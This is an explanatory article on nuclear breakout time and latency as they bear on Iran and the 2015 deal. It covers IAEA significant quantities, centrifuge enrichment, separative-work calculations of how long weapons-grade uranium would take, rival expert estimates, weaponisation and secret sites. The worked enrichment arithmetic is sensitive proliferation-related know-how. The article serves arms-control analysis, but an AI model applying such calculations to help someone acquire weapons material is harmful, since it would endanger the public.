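# Breakout time, nuclear latency and the Iran nuclear deal

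## What is breakout time, and what does it measure?

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon, counted from the decision to do so. Most discussion of it concerns Iran. The concept shaped the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the July 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. American negotiators wanted limits that would keep Iran a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The other parties to the deal were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The United States left the deal in 2018. The deal is effectively no longer in force, according to *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

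The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Safeguards are the accounting checks, seals, cameras and visits that show whether nuclear material is still in peaceful use. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must declare its whole inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, and inspectors check what it declares. Much of what outsiders know about Iran's centrifuges and uranium comes from the inspectors' reports, which analysts use to estimate breakout time.

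### Uranium and the centrifuge

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Uranium-235 can sustain such a reaction because neutrons of any speed can split it. Uranium-238 splits only when a fast neutron hits it, and it absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, so anyone who wants to build a uranium bomb has to increase the proportion of uranium-235. This process is called enrichment, and a batch's enrichment level is its percentage of uranium-235.

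Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers separate them by their small difference in weight. They combine the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which turns to gas with gentle heating, and feed the gas into a centrifuge, a cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235, and the machine draws off this richer gas. One pass achieves little, so a plant sends the gas through long chains of centrifuges, called cascades. Engineers measure the work of separation in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by how many it delivers in a year.

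Nothing in this machinery restricts it to reactor fuel. The same centrifuges can carry the same gas on to weapons-grade, and a count of atoms shows how little remains to be done once the early steps are over. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235. Suppose a plant could keep all seven, though a real one loses some with the waste:

| Enrichment level | Uranium-238 atoms left beside the seven of uranium-235 | Where it occurs |
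|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | 993 | Natural uranium |
| 3.67 percent | 184 | The ceiling under the 2015 deal; fuel for power reactors is typically below 5 percent |
| 20 percent | 28 | Some research-reactor fuel; the point where "highly enriched uranium" begins |
| 60 percent | 5 | The highest level in Iran's stockpile |
| 90 percent | 1 | Nuclear weapons |

To enrich 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to 3.67 percent, a plant has to remove about 809 atoms of uranium-238. Removing another 156 brings it to 20 percent, and removing about 27 more brings it to 90 percent. The work needed for each step also falls, though not in exact proportion to the atoms removed. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favoured the deal, puts enrichment to 20 percent at about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach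 weapons-grade. This is why a modest stock at 20 or 60 percent worries governments more than a larger one at 3.67 percent. A state could also build a crude device directly from 60 percent material.

A state can also build a bomb with plutonium. Any reactor that burns uranium makes some, because uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The state must then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel chemically, which is called reprocessing. This avoids the need to separate isotopes, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran had no reprocessing plant before the deal and that its reactor at Arak was years from completion. In Iran's case, "breakout" therefore nearly always refers to uranium.

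### One weapon's worth

An estimate of breakout time depends on how much material counts as enough for a bomb, and most analysts use the IAEA's "significant quantity." The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, and 8 kilograms of plutonium. These figures allow for material lost in conversion and manufacture. They differ from critical masses, which are the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

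Popular accounts often misstate the first figure. The 25 kilograms refer to uranium-235 alone, and weapons-grade uranium containing that much weighs about 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, gives "about 27 kg", which fits metal enriched a little above 90 percent. As UF6 gas, the same uranium weighs roughly 41 kilograms, because fluorine makes up about a third of the gas's mass. Confusing these masses can lead a reader to misjudge a stockpile by half.

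The plutonium figure also causes confusion, even among specialists. The Arms Control Association's 2020 paper gives the IAEA's significant quantity as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or four kilograms of plutonium-239. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that four kilograms is the US Department of Energy's figure and the IAEA's is eight. He also disputes the common belief that a significant quantity is the minimum needed for a bomb. The IAEA uses it to schedule inspections often enough that nobody can remove that much material between visits. Moore estimates that if the agency halved its plutonium figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to fund the extra inspections.

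States with experience building nuclear weapons have made warheads from less than a significant quantity. The Arms Control Association expects that Iran, which has never built a device, would need the full amount or more, to cover waste. An analyst who assumes a bomb needs less material will calculate a shorter breakout time for the same centrifuges and uranium.

### From the decision to the bomb

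The breakout clock stops earlier than many newspaper readers suppose. As the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* has it, the milestone is enough uranium hexafluoride gas for one bomb, and at that moment no bomb exists. Weaponisation is the name for what remains. The state has to turn the gas into powder and the powder into metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble it with the explosives and other components, and fit the result to something that can deliver it, in Iran's case most likely a ballistic missile. Set out in order of time, the terms look like this:

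| Point on the timeline | What the state does | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Years before any decision | Builds centrifuges, trains engineers, perhaps stockpiles enriched uranium | Nuclear latency |
| Day 0 | Decides to produce weapons-grade material | The breakout clock starts |
| Day 0 until there is enough gas for one bomb | Enriches to about 90 percent, at known sites | Breakout time |
| The same stretch, out of sight | Enriches at secret sites | Sneak-out |
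| Until there is a deliverable weapon | Makes the metal core, builds the device, fits it to a missile | Weaponisation |

The last stage can overlap with the earlier ones, since engineers can prepare explosives and electronics while the centrifuges are still running. When the talks ended in 2015, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need a year to produce the material and a year for everything else. They assumed that Iran could do both at once, so the Congressional Research Service gives the total as about a year. In an Israeli assessment that leaked in June 2020, Iran was six months from breakout, when it would have enough material for a bomb, and about two years from the bomb itself.

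Heinonen describes sneak-out through an entirely separate production chain, hidden from the uranium mine onwards, and a mixed version in which Iran makes low-enriched gas at a declared plant and then moves it to a small secret one for the final step. A published breakout time normally counts only the known sites. He also describes a slower danger, "creep-out", in which a state stretches the permitted limits a little at a time. His example is the interim agreement of November 2013. Iran's stock of 3.5 percent gas should have been below 7.5 tons, but no IAEA report in the following period showed it below that level.

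Nuclear latency, the broadest of these terms, is the ability to build nuclear weapons in a state that has not done so. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes latency as a spectrum. A country with a uranium mine and a research reactor is near the bottom, while one with large enrichment or reprocessing plants, experts in the relevant explosives, and suitable missiles is near the top. Scholars do not agree on the point at which such a country becomes a "threshold state", a loose label for one that could build a bomb soon after deciding to.

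Breakout time measures only one part of latency, how fast a country could produce the material for a bomb. Neither measures intent, and many countries have some latency without any sign of wanting a bomb. Hedging means deliberately keeping the option within reach without taking it. The proliferation scholars Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran call it "latency with intent".

### From timely warning to breakout

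The worry behind breakout time predates the dispute over Iran's centrifuges. In 1976 Albert Wohlstetter, known for his studies of surprise attack at the RAND Corporation, published "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" in *Foreign Policy*. Krepon (2009), in *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*, calls the essay prescient.

Wohlstetter wrote about the civilian nuclear trade. The rules at the time forbade a state without nuclear weapons to divert material from peaceful use, and inspectors looked for diversion. But the same state could lawfully separate plutonium from its spent fuel, or import highly enriched uranium for research, and stockpile either. It could come within hours of a bomb while the inspectors had nothing to report. Wohlstetter compared this with the United States in the spring of 1947, when it was the only nuclear power but had its bombs in pieces and no trained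 team to assemble them. He argued that a country that kept every promise could now be closer to a plutonium explosion than the United States had been then. Its government need not have planned this, since it could build the civilian plants first and decide later whether to make a bomb.

Many in the nuclear industry replied that plutonium from power reactors was too impure for a dependable weapon, and Wohlstetter spent much of the essay disputing that. His larger point does not depend on this argument, because it concerns the purpose of inspection. Catching a violation is useful only if other governments still have time to act on it, a requirement known as "timely warning". American planners in 1946 had hoped that their scheme of international control would give two to three years of warning. A stock of separated plutonium would leave almost none, however good the inspectors were, so Wohlstetter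 wanted supplier countries to keep such material out of reach altogether.

The IAEA uses similar reasoning in its inspections. For each type of material, it estimates a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and one to three weeks for their pure compounds. Plutonium still inside spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The shorter the time, the sooner inspectors have to notice a loss. All the estimates assume that the state has already built and tested its conversion plants and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon, so they are cautious for planning inspections but too short to predict how long a beginner would take.

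By the end of 2008 analysts were using the word "breakout" for Iran, at first mainly to describe how much enriched uranium it had rather than how quickly it could make a bomb. David Albright, Jacqueline Shire and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, asked whether Iran had a "breakout capability". According to NIAC's *Has Iran Achieved a Nuclear Weapons Breakout Capability?* (2008), they based their answer on the weight of Iran's uranium. Press reports gave a figure of 630 kilograms of enriched gas, but without the fluorine this was only about 425 kilograms of uranium, and Iran would need 700 to 800 kilograms for a weapon. Albright told the Council on Foreign Relations that the first level of breakout capability was having enough low-enriched uranium to make one bomb. In February 2009 he judged that Iran had reached that level,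 adding, as the Ploughshares foundation reported, that this was "a capability, not a decision".

Breakout time is more useful to a negotiator than a threshold in kilograms, which is of little help once the other side has crossed it. A single number of months can reflect the centrifuges, the size of the stockpile and its enrichment level together, and a negotiator can try to lengthen it by seeking limits on any of them. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout had been "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks. The one-year goal put a figure on Wohlstetter's idea of timely warning. The April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service paper also cites Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council staff and wrote that the goal's purpose was to leave enough time "to generate an international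 response".

The same State Department official acknowledged that the figure had also helped sell the deal and had become "an important political yardstick" for judging it. In Washington, supporters cited the twelve months as proof that the deal had rolled back Iran's programme, while critics complained that it secured only twelve months, and only for the first decade.

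## How is a breakout estimate calculated?

A breakout estimate depends on a few inputs: how much weapons-grade uranium one bomb takes, how much enriched uranium the state already has and at what level, how many centrifuges it has and of which type, how much enrichment work each machine does in a year, and how long it takes to set everything up. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* notes that most of these inputs come from IAEA reports. The output of a single machine is harder to know, and analysts usually infer it from how much enriched uranium a plant has produced.

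### The separative-work formula

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and puts out two. One is the enriched product. The other is the tails, the waste, which still contains some uranium-235. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a class on nuclear economics, sets out the bookkeeping. The feed must weigh as much as the product and the tails together, and the same holds for the uranium-235 in them. Let F, P and W be the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and f, p and w the fraction of uranium-235 in each:

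F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

Together these give the feed needed for a given amount of product: F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w). The work then follows from the standard formula:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

V is the value function, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. V measures how thoroughly a kilogram of uranium has been separated. It is zero for a half-and-half mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so depleted tails and weapons-grade product both have a high value. The formula subtracts the value of what went into the plant from the total value of what comes out. According to the MIT handout, the result is proportional to the amount of material flowing through an ideal plant, and therefore to the machines and energy needed.

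The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the waste, or tails. Leaving less saves natural uranium but takes more enrichment work. Tails typically contain 0.3 to 0.4 percent uranium-235, according to Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute.

### The 2015 limits, worked through

The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and keep 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The 300 kilograms is the weight of the gas UF6, about two-thirds of which is uranium. The table uses tails of 0.3 percent and an output of 0.9 SWU a year per machine. The value function is 1.7578 for 90 percent uranium, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8689 for natural uranium.

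| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) | 218.25 kg |
| Tails left over | 218.25 − 1 | 217.25 kg |
| Work for 1 kg at 90 percent | 1.7578 + 217.25 × 5.7713 − 218.25 × 4.8689 | 192.9 SWU |
| Weapons-grade uranium in one significant quantity | 25 ÷ 0.90 | 27.78 kg |
| Work for one significant quantity | 27.78 × 192.9 | 5,359 SWU |
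| Uranium in the permitted stock | 300 × 0.676 | 202.8 kg |
| Work already done on that stock | 202.8 × 4.656 | 944 SWU |
| Work still to do | 5,359 − 944 | 4,415 SWU |
| What the machines do in a year | 5,060 × 0.9 | 4,554 SWU |
| Breakout time | 4,415 ÷ 4,554 × 12 | 11.6 months |

The 4.656 in the seventh row is the SWU needed to make one kilogram at 3.67 percent, from the same formula. The stock's work can be subtracted from the total because separative work adds up, provided the tails stay at the same level throughout. A longer calculation also gives 4,415 SWU. Iran could turn the 202.8 kilograms into about 7.6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, using 526 SWU, and would then have to make the other 20.2 kilograms from natural uranium, using 3,889 SWU. The permitted stock would therefore provide little more than a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb.

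The estimate changes considerably with the output per machine. If each machine produces 0.7 SWU instead of 0.9, the same 4,415 SWU take 15 months, and at 1.0 SWU they take 10.5 months.

The estimate also depends on other assumptions. If Iran left 0.4 percent uranium-235 in the tails, it would use more natural uranium, about 5.9 tonnes instead of 4.4, but would need less enrichment work, and the time would fall to 10.4 months. A state in a hurry with plenty of natural uranium would probably make that trade. Aiming for 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, instead of the 27.8 kilograms that contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, gives 10.2 months from the original table. Nobody outside the US government can say exactly which of these assumptions its experts used.

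### Why uranium at 20 percent is most of the way there

The formula also shows how much a stock of enriched uranium shortens a breakout. The next table shows what it takes to reach 90 percent from four starting points, with tails at 0.3 percent. The last column assumes that Iran has enough starting material for one significant quantity and uses the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allows, at 0.9 SWU each.

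| Starting material | Feed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Work for 1 kg at 90 percent | Share of the work already done | Time for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 SWU | None | 14 months |
| 3.67 percent | 27 kg | 69 SWU | 64 percent | 5 months |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90 percent | 6 weeks |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98 percent | 10 days |

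The feed column fits the earlier count of atoms: most of the unwanted uranium-238 is gone by the time the uranium reaches 20 percent.

Other published figures are similar. Henderson used a spreadsheet built by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first test of a hydrogen weapon. With tails of 0.4 percent, it gave 170 SWU per kilogram starting from natural uranium, 63 from 3.67 percent and 18 from 19.75 percent, so about a tenth of the work again remains at 20 percent. Heinonen told the Jerusalem Post, in *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*, that enriching one tonne of natural uranium to 4 or 5 percent takes 800 to 900 SWU, and enriching it all the way to weapons-grade takes 1,300. By those figures, reactor fuel has already taken about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons-grade, close to the 64 percent in the table. His totals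 are higher than the first table would give for a tonne because they correspond to tails of about 0.2 percent.

In 2015 Iran still had about 228 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, most of it as powder, scrap or reactor fuel. By the formula, 34 kilograms of it would represent about 1,300 SWU of enrichment work, more than the entire 300 kilograms of gas that the deal allowed. If Iran had been able to use those 34 kilograms from the first day, the estimated breakout time would have fallen from 11.6 months to about eight.

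### Why experts differ about the same programme

The International Business Times' *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* reported an October 2013 estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran could break out in 1.0 to 1.6 months. By early 2015 the usual figure was two to three months. Part of the increase came from a real change in Iran's stockpile. The 2013 estimate assumed that Iran would feed all its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent back into the centrifuges, but under the interim agreement of November 2013 Iran diluted that gas or converted it to oxide. The Institute found that the agreement had lengthened breakout time to about two months.

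Estimates for a single date also varied, partly because analysts counted different machines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) lists 18,458 IR-1s installed in Iran's two plants, about 10,180 of them running, and 1,008 newer IR-2ms. In a Washington Institute fact sheet from the same year, Heinonen estimated a breakout time of three months, starting from Iran's 3.5 percent gas and using the 9,000 machines he counted as working. The estimate fell to four to six weeks if Iran also switched on the other 9,000. Adding the IR-2ms would cut these times by a third. Secretary of State Kerry was then speaking of "about two months".

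Different assumptions about the size of the bomb and the level of the tails produced a gap nearly as large. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also assumed about 9,000 working IR-1s and 3.5 percent gas, but it arrived at 1.6 months where Heinonen had three, even though it credited each machine with a lower output. Its estimate was shorter because it assumed a smaller bomb, with 16 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in its core, or 20 kilograms including manufacturing losses, and tails containing 1 percent uranium-235. Leaving that much in the tails cuts the work per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from 71 SWU to 48 but takes about a quarter more gas. By the Project's estimate, Iran had enough 3.5 percent gas for about seven bombs, so the extra gas would not have been a constraint.

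Analysts had little evidence for the output of the IR-1, and what they had conflicted. Heinonen and Henderson's 2015 Washington Institute paper, *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, collects the figures. US officials used 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, and Iran used 0.66. In August 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. SWUs can be measured in kilograms of uranium or of UF6, and the two differ by a third. Heinonen and Henderson assumed that Salehi meant UF6, which makes his figure about 1.3 in the usual unit, and concluded that breakout under the planned limits could take seven or eight months. Put into the first table above, 1.3 SWU gives eight months and Iran's 0.66 gives almost sixteen.

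The Wisconsin Project calculated an average of 0.79 from production data at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It warns that this average may mislead, because Iran could have run more machines while the inspectors were away, making each one look more productive than it was, or could have deliberately slowed the machines. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends a figure of about 1.0 by arguing that Iran wanted a large stock of enriched uranium that other countries would have to accept, and so had little reason to hold its machines back for eight years. This inference about motive is reasonable, but it does not establish how well the IR-1 would run if Iran pushed it.

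Analysts knew even less about the newer machines, since Iran had never used them for regular production. Heinonen's fact sheet rates the IR-2m at 5 SWU, and his paper with Henderson gives 3 to 5. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) uses about 3.6, derived from IAEA data on 164 machines running together. It also cites a 2013 Institute study of a hypothetical secret plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, which estimated that breakout would take 2.2 months at 5 SWU and 4.5 months at 3 SWU.

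### Ideal machines and real ones

The separative-work formula describes a plant in which nothing goes wrong. Albright and Burkhard object to using it alone for Iran because it underestimates breakout time. The Institute therefore worked for several years with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia, who simulated how Iran's plants would behave if Iran tried to make weapons-grade uranium in them. The Institute's calculator corrects the formula using those simulations. It allows for breakage and other inefficiencies and, in most cases, about two weeks of set-up before enrichment begins.

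The corrections add about two-thirds to the estimate for Iran before the deal took effect. Iran then had over 18,000 IR-1s and far more 3.5 percent gas than one bomb needs. With 0.9 SWU per machine and tails of 0.3 percent, the plain formula gives about 1.3 months for 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The Institute's calculator, which includes set-up time, gives 2.2 months. Published estimates that include such corrections are therefore not directly comparable with those that omit them.

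They also mean that the first table's agreement with the official year is partly luck, because its two omissions nearly cancel out. The table leaves out the thousands of centrifuges that Iran would remove and store under the deal. Albright and Burkhard assume that Iran would start reinstalling stored IR-1s at a rate of two cascades, or about 340 machines, a month. Adding them to the table lowers the time from 11.6 months to about nine. The calculator's corrections, which the table also omits, raise it again, and the calculator's result for the deal's limits is 12.4 months.

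The bigger question was whether Iran would also reinstall its thousand stored IR-2ms. Albright and Burkhard think it would, because these were the best machines it had in quantity and they seemed to break less often than the IR-1. If Iran had all of them running after three months, breakout time would drop to seven or eight months. The plain formula gives much the same result, because a thousand IR-2ms at 3.6 SWU each would nearly double the capacity that the deal allowed. Albright and Burkhard report that senior US Department of Energy officials told one of them several times that the American estimate assumed Iran would not reinstall any IR-2ms. The published twelve-month figure depended on that assumption, but it was missing from most of the public debate.

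### How the American estimate was made, and attacked

Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told the Senate that the administration's method was classified but, as he understood from officials, similar in approach to the Institute's. Sanger and Broad (2015), in *In U.S. Labs, a Race to Stop Iran*, reported in the New York Times that a secret replica of Iranian nuclear facilities stood at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Its centrifuges included some that Libya had surrendered more than a decade earlier, according to *The U.S. Has Set Up A 'Secret Replica' Of Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2015), a blog post reprinting the article's opening. Unlike private groups, government scientists could therefore draw on physical machines when negotiators asked whether a proposed limit would preserve the one-year breakout time. Business Insider's *There's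 another huge potential problem with the coming Iran deal* criticised the Times report for giving little idea of how the scientists used the replica, and outsiders still could not check the result. Some outside estimates started from the official figure, including the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, which scaled the twelve months to estimate other cases.

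Albright got the same answer as the government when he used its inputs. For about 6,000 IR-1s, 300 kilograms of 3.5 percent gas and no usable 20 percent uranium, the Institute estimated an average of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12. He disagreed with the administration about the 20 percent uranium that Iran held as powder, scrap and fuel. The administration seemed ready to treat this material as unavailable once Iran had mixed it with aluminium for reactor fuel, while Albright thought Iran could recover some of it. If Iran recovered 34 kilograms within six months, the average would fall to 10 or 11 months and the minimum to about nine. This drop is smaller than the plain formula gives, partly because the recovered uranium would become available only after Iran had spent months enriching from lower levels.

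In *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, published by the Belfer Center days before the deal was concluded, Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas accepted that the official assumptions led to a breakout time of one year but disputed those assumptions. He assumed that 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium was enough for a bomb, citing a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, which halved the time to six months. If Iran also reconverted a sixth of its nearly 20 percent enriched uranium, he estimated four months, and if it reinstalled centrifuges as well, starting with the IR-2ms, three. The six-month figure was, if anything, cautious. A 13-kilogram bomb needs about 2,500 SWU, and the permitted stock already covers 944 of them, so the formula gives about four months before any other change.

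The dispute is therefore about Kuperman's premises. The Brookings commentary agrees with him that Iran would use its stored centrifuges, but doubts it could install them as fast as he assumes. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 in one year and about 6,000 in the next, and centrifuges installed in a hurry tend to break. The commentary expects Iran to want a full significant quantity for its first bomb, having risked so much to build it. It also expected that Iran could ship the 20 percent scrap abroad. Kuperman's small bomb is physically possible, but Iran could not be sure it would work without a test. Whether to count it depends on whether the estimate should describe Iran's most likely course or the fastest one that cannot be ruled out.

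The main estimates for the 2015 limits compare as follows:

| Estimate | Uranium for one bomb | Output per IR-1 | Stored machines brought back | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Method classified | 0.9 to 1.0 SWU | IR-1s only | 12 months |
| Albright and Burkhard, official assumption | 25 kg, weapons-grade | Corrected by simulation | IR-1s only | 12.4 months |
| Albright and Burkhard, own view | 25 kg, weapons-grade | Corrected by simulation | IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms | 7 to 8 months |
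| Heinonen and Henderson, Washington Institute | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1.3 SWU | None | 7 to 8 months |
| Wisconsin Project | 20 kg, including losses | 0.79 SWU | None | 12 months |
| Kuperman, Belfer Center | 13 kg, weapons-grade | As in the US estimate | IR-2ms first, then IR-1s | 3 months |

The Wisconsin Project also estimated twelve months, the official figure, but it assumed a smaller bomb and weaker centrifuges and ignored the enriched uranium Iran was allowed to keep. The match is therefore weaker confirmation of the official figure than it seems.

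Estimators also meant different things by their numbers. In 2015 Albright treated the average of his simulated results as the best indicator and the minimum as the worst case. By 2020 he and Burkhard presented their figure as a "realistic minimum time", a worst case consistent with what was known about Iran's programme. They argued that nobody could assign sensible probabilities to the alternatives.

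Every version of the calculation depends on the inspectors' figures for centrifuges and uranium. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the IAEA could no longer verify exactly how large Iran's uranium stock was at any given moment. It could check the uranium Iran had taken out of the enrichment process, but had to rely on what Iran told it about the material still inside the plants.

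## What does a breakout estimate leave out?

A breakout estimate covers only part of the route to a nuclear arsenal, even if its figures for Iran's centrifuges and uranium are perfect. It stops when a state has enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb, counts only enrichment at known sites, and assumes the state has decided to build a bomb. Some of these omissions make the danger look nearer than it is, and others make it look more distant.

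A breakout estimate covers only fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Levite and Dalton, 2026), lists four things a state needs besides this material before it can quickly acquire usable weapons: the ability to build a warhead around it, a means of delivery, armed forces organised to keep and use the weapons, and a strategy for holding the option open.

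### The steps after the gas

Weaponisation, the work of turning the gas into a deliverable bomb, usually also includes testing. According to the Arms Control Association's 2014 *Background and Status of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, states have typically set off several nuclear explosions to perfect their designs, especially the small, light ones that missiles need. They also fly missiles with dummy warheads to check the non-nuclear parts.

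Estimates of how long this would take Iran run from several months to about two years. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015), an op-ed from an organisation that works to prevent wars, gave a range of 6 to 18 months, depending on how far Iran had taken its earlier weapons research. The Arms Control Association and the Congressional Research Service have collected most of the others:

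| Who, and when | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association, 2014 | Several months or longer | From gas to a weapon on its delivery vehicle |
| Crisis Group, March 2015 | 6 to 18 months | The same steps |
| US intelligence agencies, 2015 | One year | Everything except the material, and able to overlap with enrichment |
| Israeli assessment, leaked June 2020 | About two years | From the decision to the bomb, with six months for the material |
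| Former US officials, cited in August 2020 | About a year | Weaponisation |
| State Department official, April 2022 | About a year | Weaponisation by Iran's "fastest reasonable path" |
| General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, March 2023 | Several months | "An actual nuclear weapon"; he did not explain his assumptions |

The estimates differ partly because they measure the time needed to reach different goals. The Institute for Science and International Security distinguishes a rushed effort to make a few crude weapons from a programme that could produce missile warheads every year. It reports that, according to most assessments, the larger programme would take a few years.

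They also depend on a disputed history. In November 2011 the IAEA published evidence of an Iranian programme called the Amad Plan, which covered the whole range of weapons work, from producing nuclear material to adapting a warhead to the Shahab-3 missile. Iran called the evidence a fabrication. World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons* reprints the summary of the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, in which US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with "moderate-to-high confidence" that it was at least keeping the option open.

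The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons* disputes the halt. It describes the Amad Plan as an effort to build five weapons and argues that no evidence has emerged that Iran stopped its weaponisation work after 2003. That is weaker than evidence that the work continued, though outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind the American judgment either. If the Institute is right, the shorter estimates in the table become more plausible. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that, according to IAEA reports, Iran has neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable system for detonating the explosives, and that it may lack experience in making uranium metal.

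Treating breakout time as the time to a bomb makes the bomb seem nearer than it is, and the error grows as breakout time shrinks. Official estimates in 2015 put both the material and a finished bomb about a year away under the deal. In the spring of 2022, American officials estimated that Iran could produce the material in as little as one week but would still need about a year to build the weapon, so the official estimate of the time to a bomb had hardly changed.

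However, the extra months are less useful as warning than they seem. Enrichment needs a large plant that inspectors can visit, whereas a state can do much of the remaining work in small laboratories. The Arms Control Association, which stresses how much work remains after breakout, accepts that a state could hide this stage more easily. Once the gas has left a known plant, other governments might have a year to act but not know where to look. The end of breakout may therefore be their last good chance to intervene, even though no bomb yet exists. The Association objects to treating it as a deadline because this can serve to justify a military strike, which would only delay the programme and might persuade Iran that it needed a bomb.

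### One bomb is not an arsenal

A state with enough material for only one bomb must either keep an untested weapon that may not work or test it and have none left. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) made this its first objection in 2015 to Secretary Kerry's breakout figures. It argued that material for two bombs would give Iran some deterrent only if the test succeeded, and that even material for three would be a gamble. It noted that North Korea's first two tests failed.

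Crisis Group estimated that requiring two bombs instead of one doubles breakout time. Under the 2015 limits the increase would be slightly larger, because Iran could use its permitted stock of enriched uranium only once. The formula that gave 11.6 months for one significant quantity gives almost 26 months for two and about 40 for three. In this respect, the usual estimate, for one bomb, made Iran under the deal look much closer to a working deterrent than it was.

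The correction shrinks as the stock of enriched uranium grows. A state with the same 5,060 centrifuges and plenty of uranium gas enriched to 60 percent would need about ten days to produce enough material for each bomb, or about a month for three. The objection was strong in 2015 but had lost most of its force by November 2024, when US intelligence judged that Iran's stock, if enriched further, would be enough for more than a dozen weapons.

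### Secret sites

Breakout estimates also assume that the state uses plants the inspectors know about. US intelligence agencies long thought that Iran would be more likely to use secret ones, and Crisis Group named North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania as states that had tried to get a bomb that way. Iran itself had kept much of its sensitive nuclear work from the IAEA for nearly 20 years.

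Iran began building both of its enrichment plants in secret. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, revealed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz. Iran acknowledged the plant in February 2003 and let the IAEA visit. At the time, the plant had about 100 centrifuges in a pilot cascade. The second plant, Fordow, is in a bunker inside a mountain. France, the United Kingdom and the United States announced its existence in September 2009, and Iran apparently told the IAEA about it only after learning that Western intelligence agencies knew.

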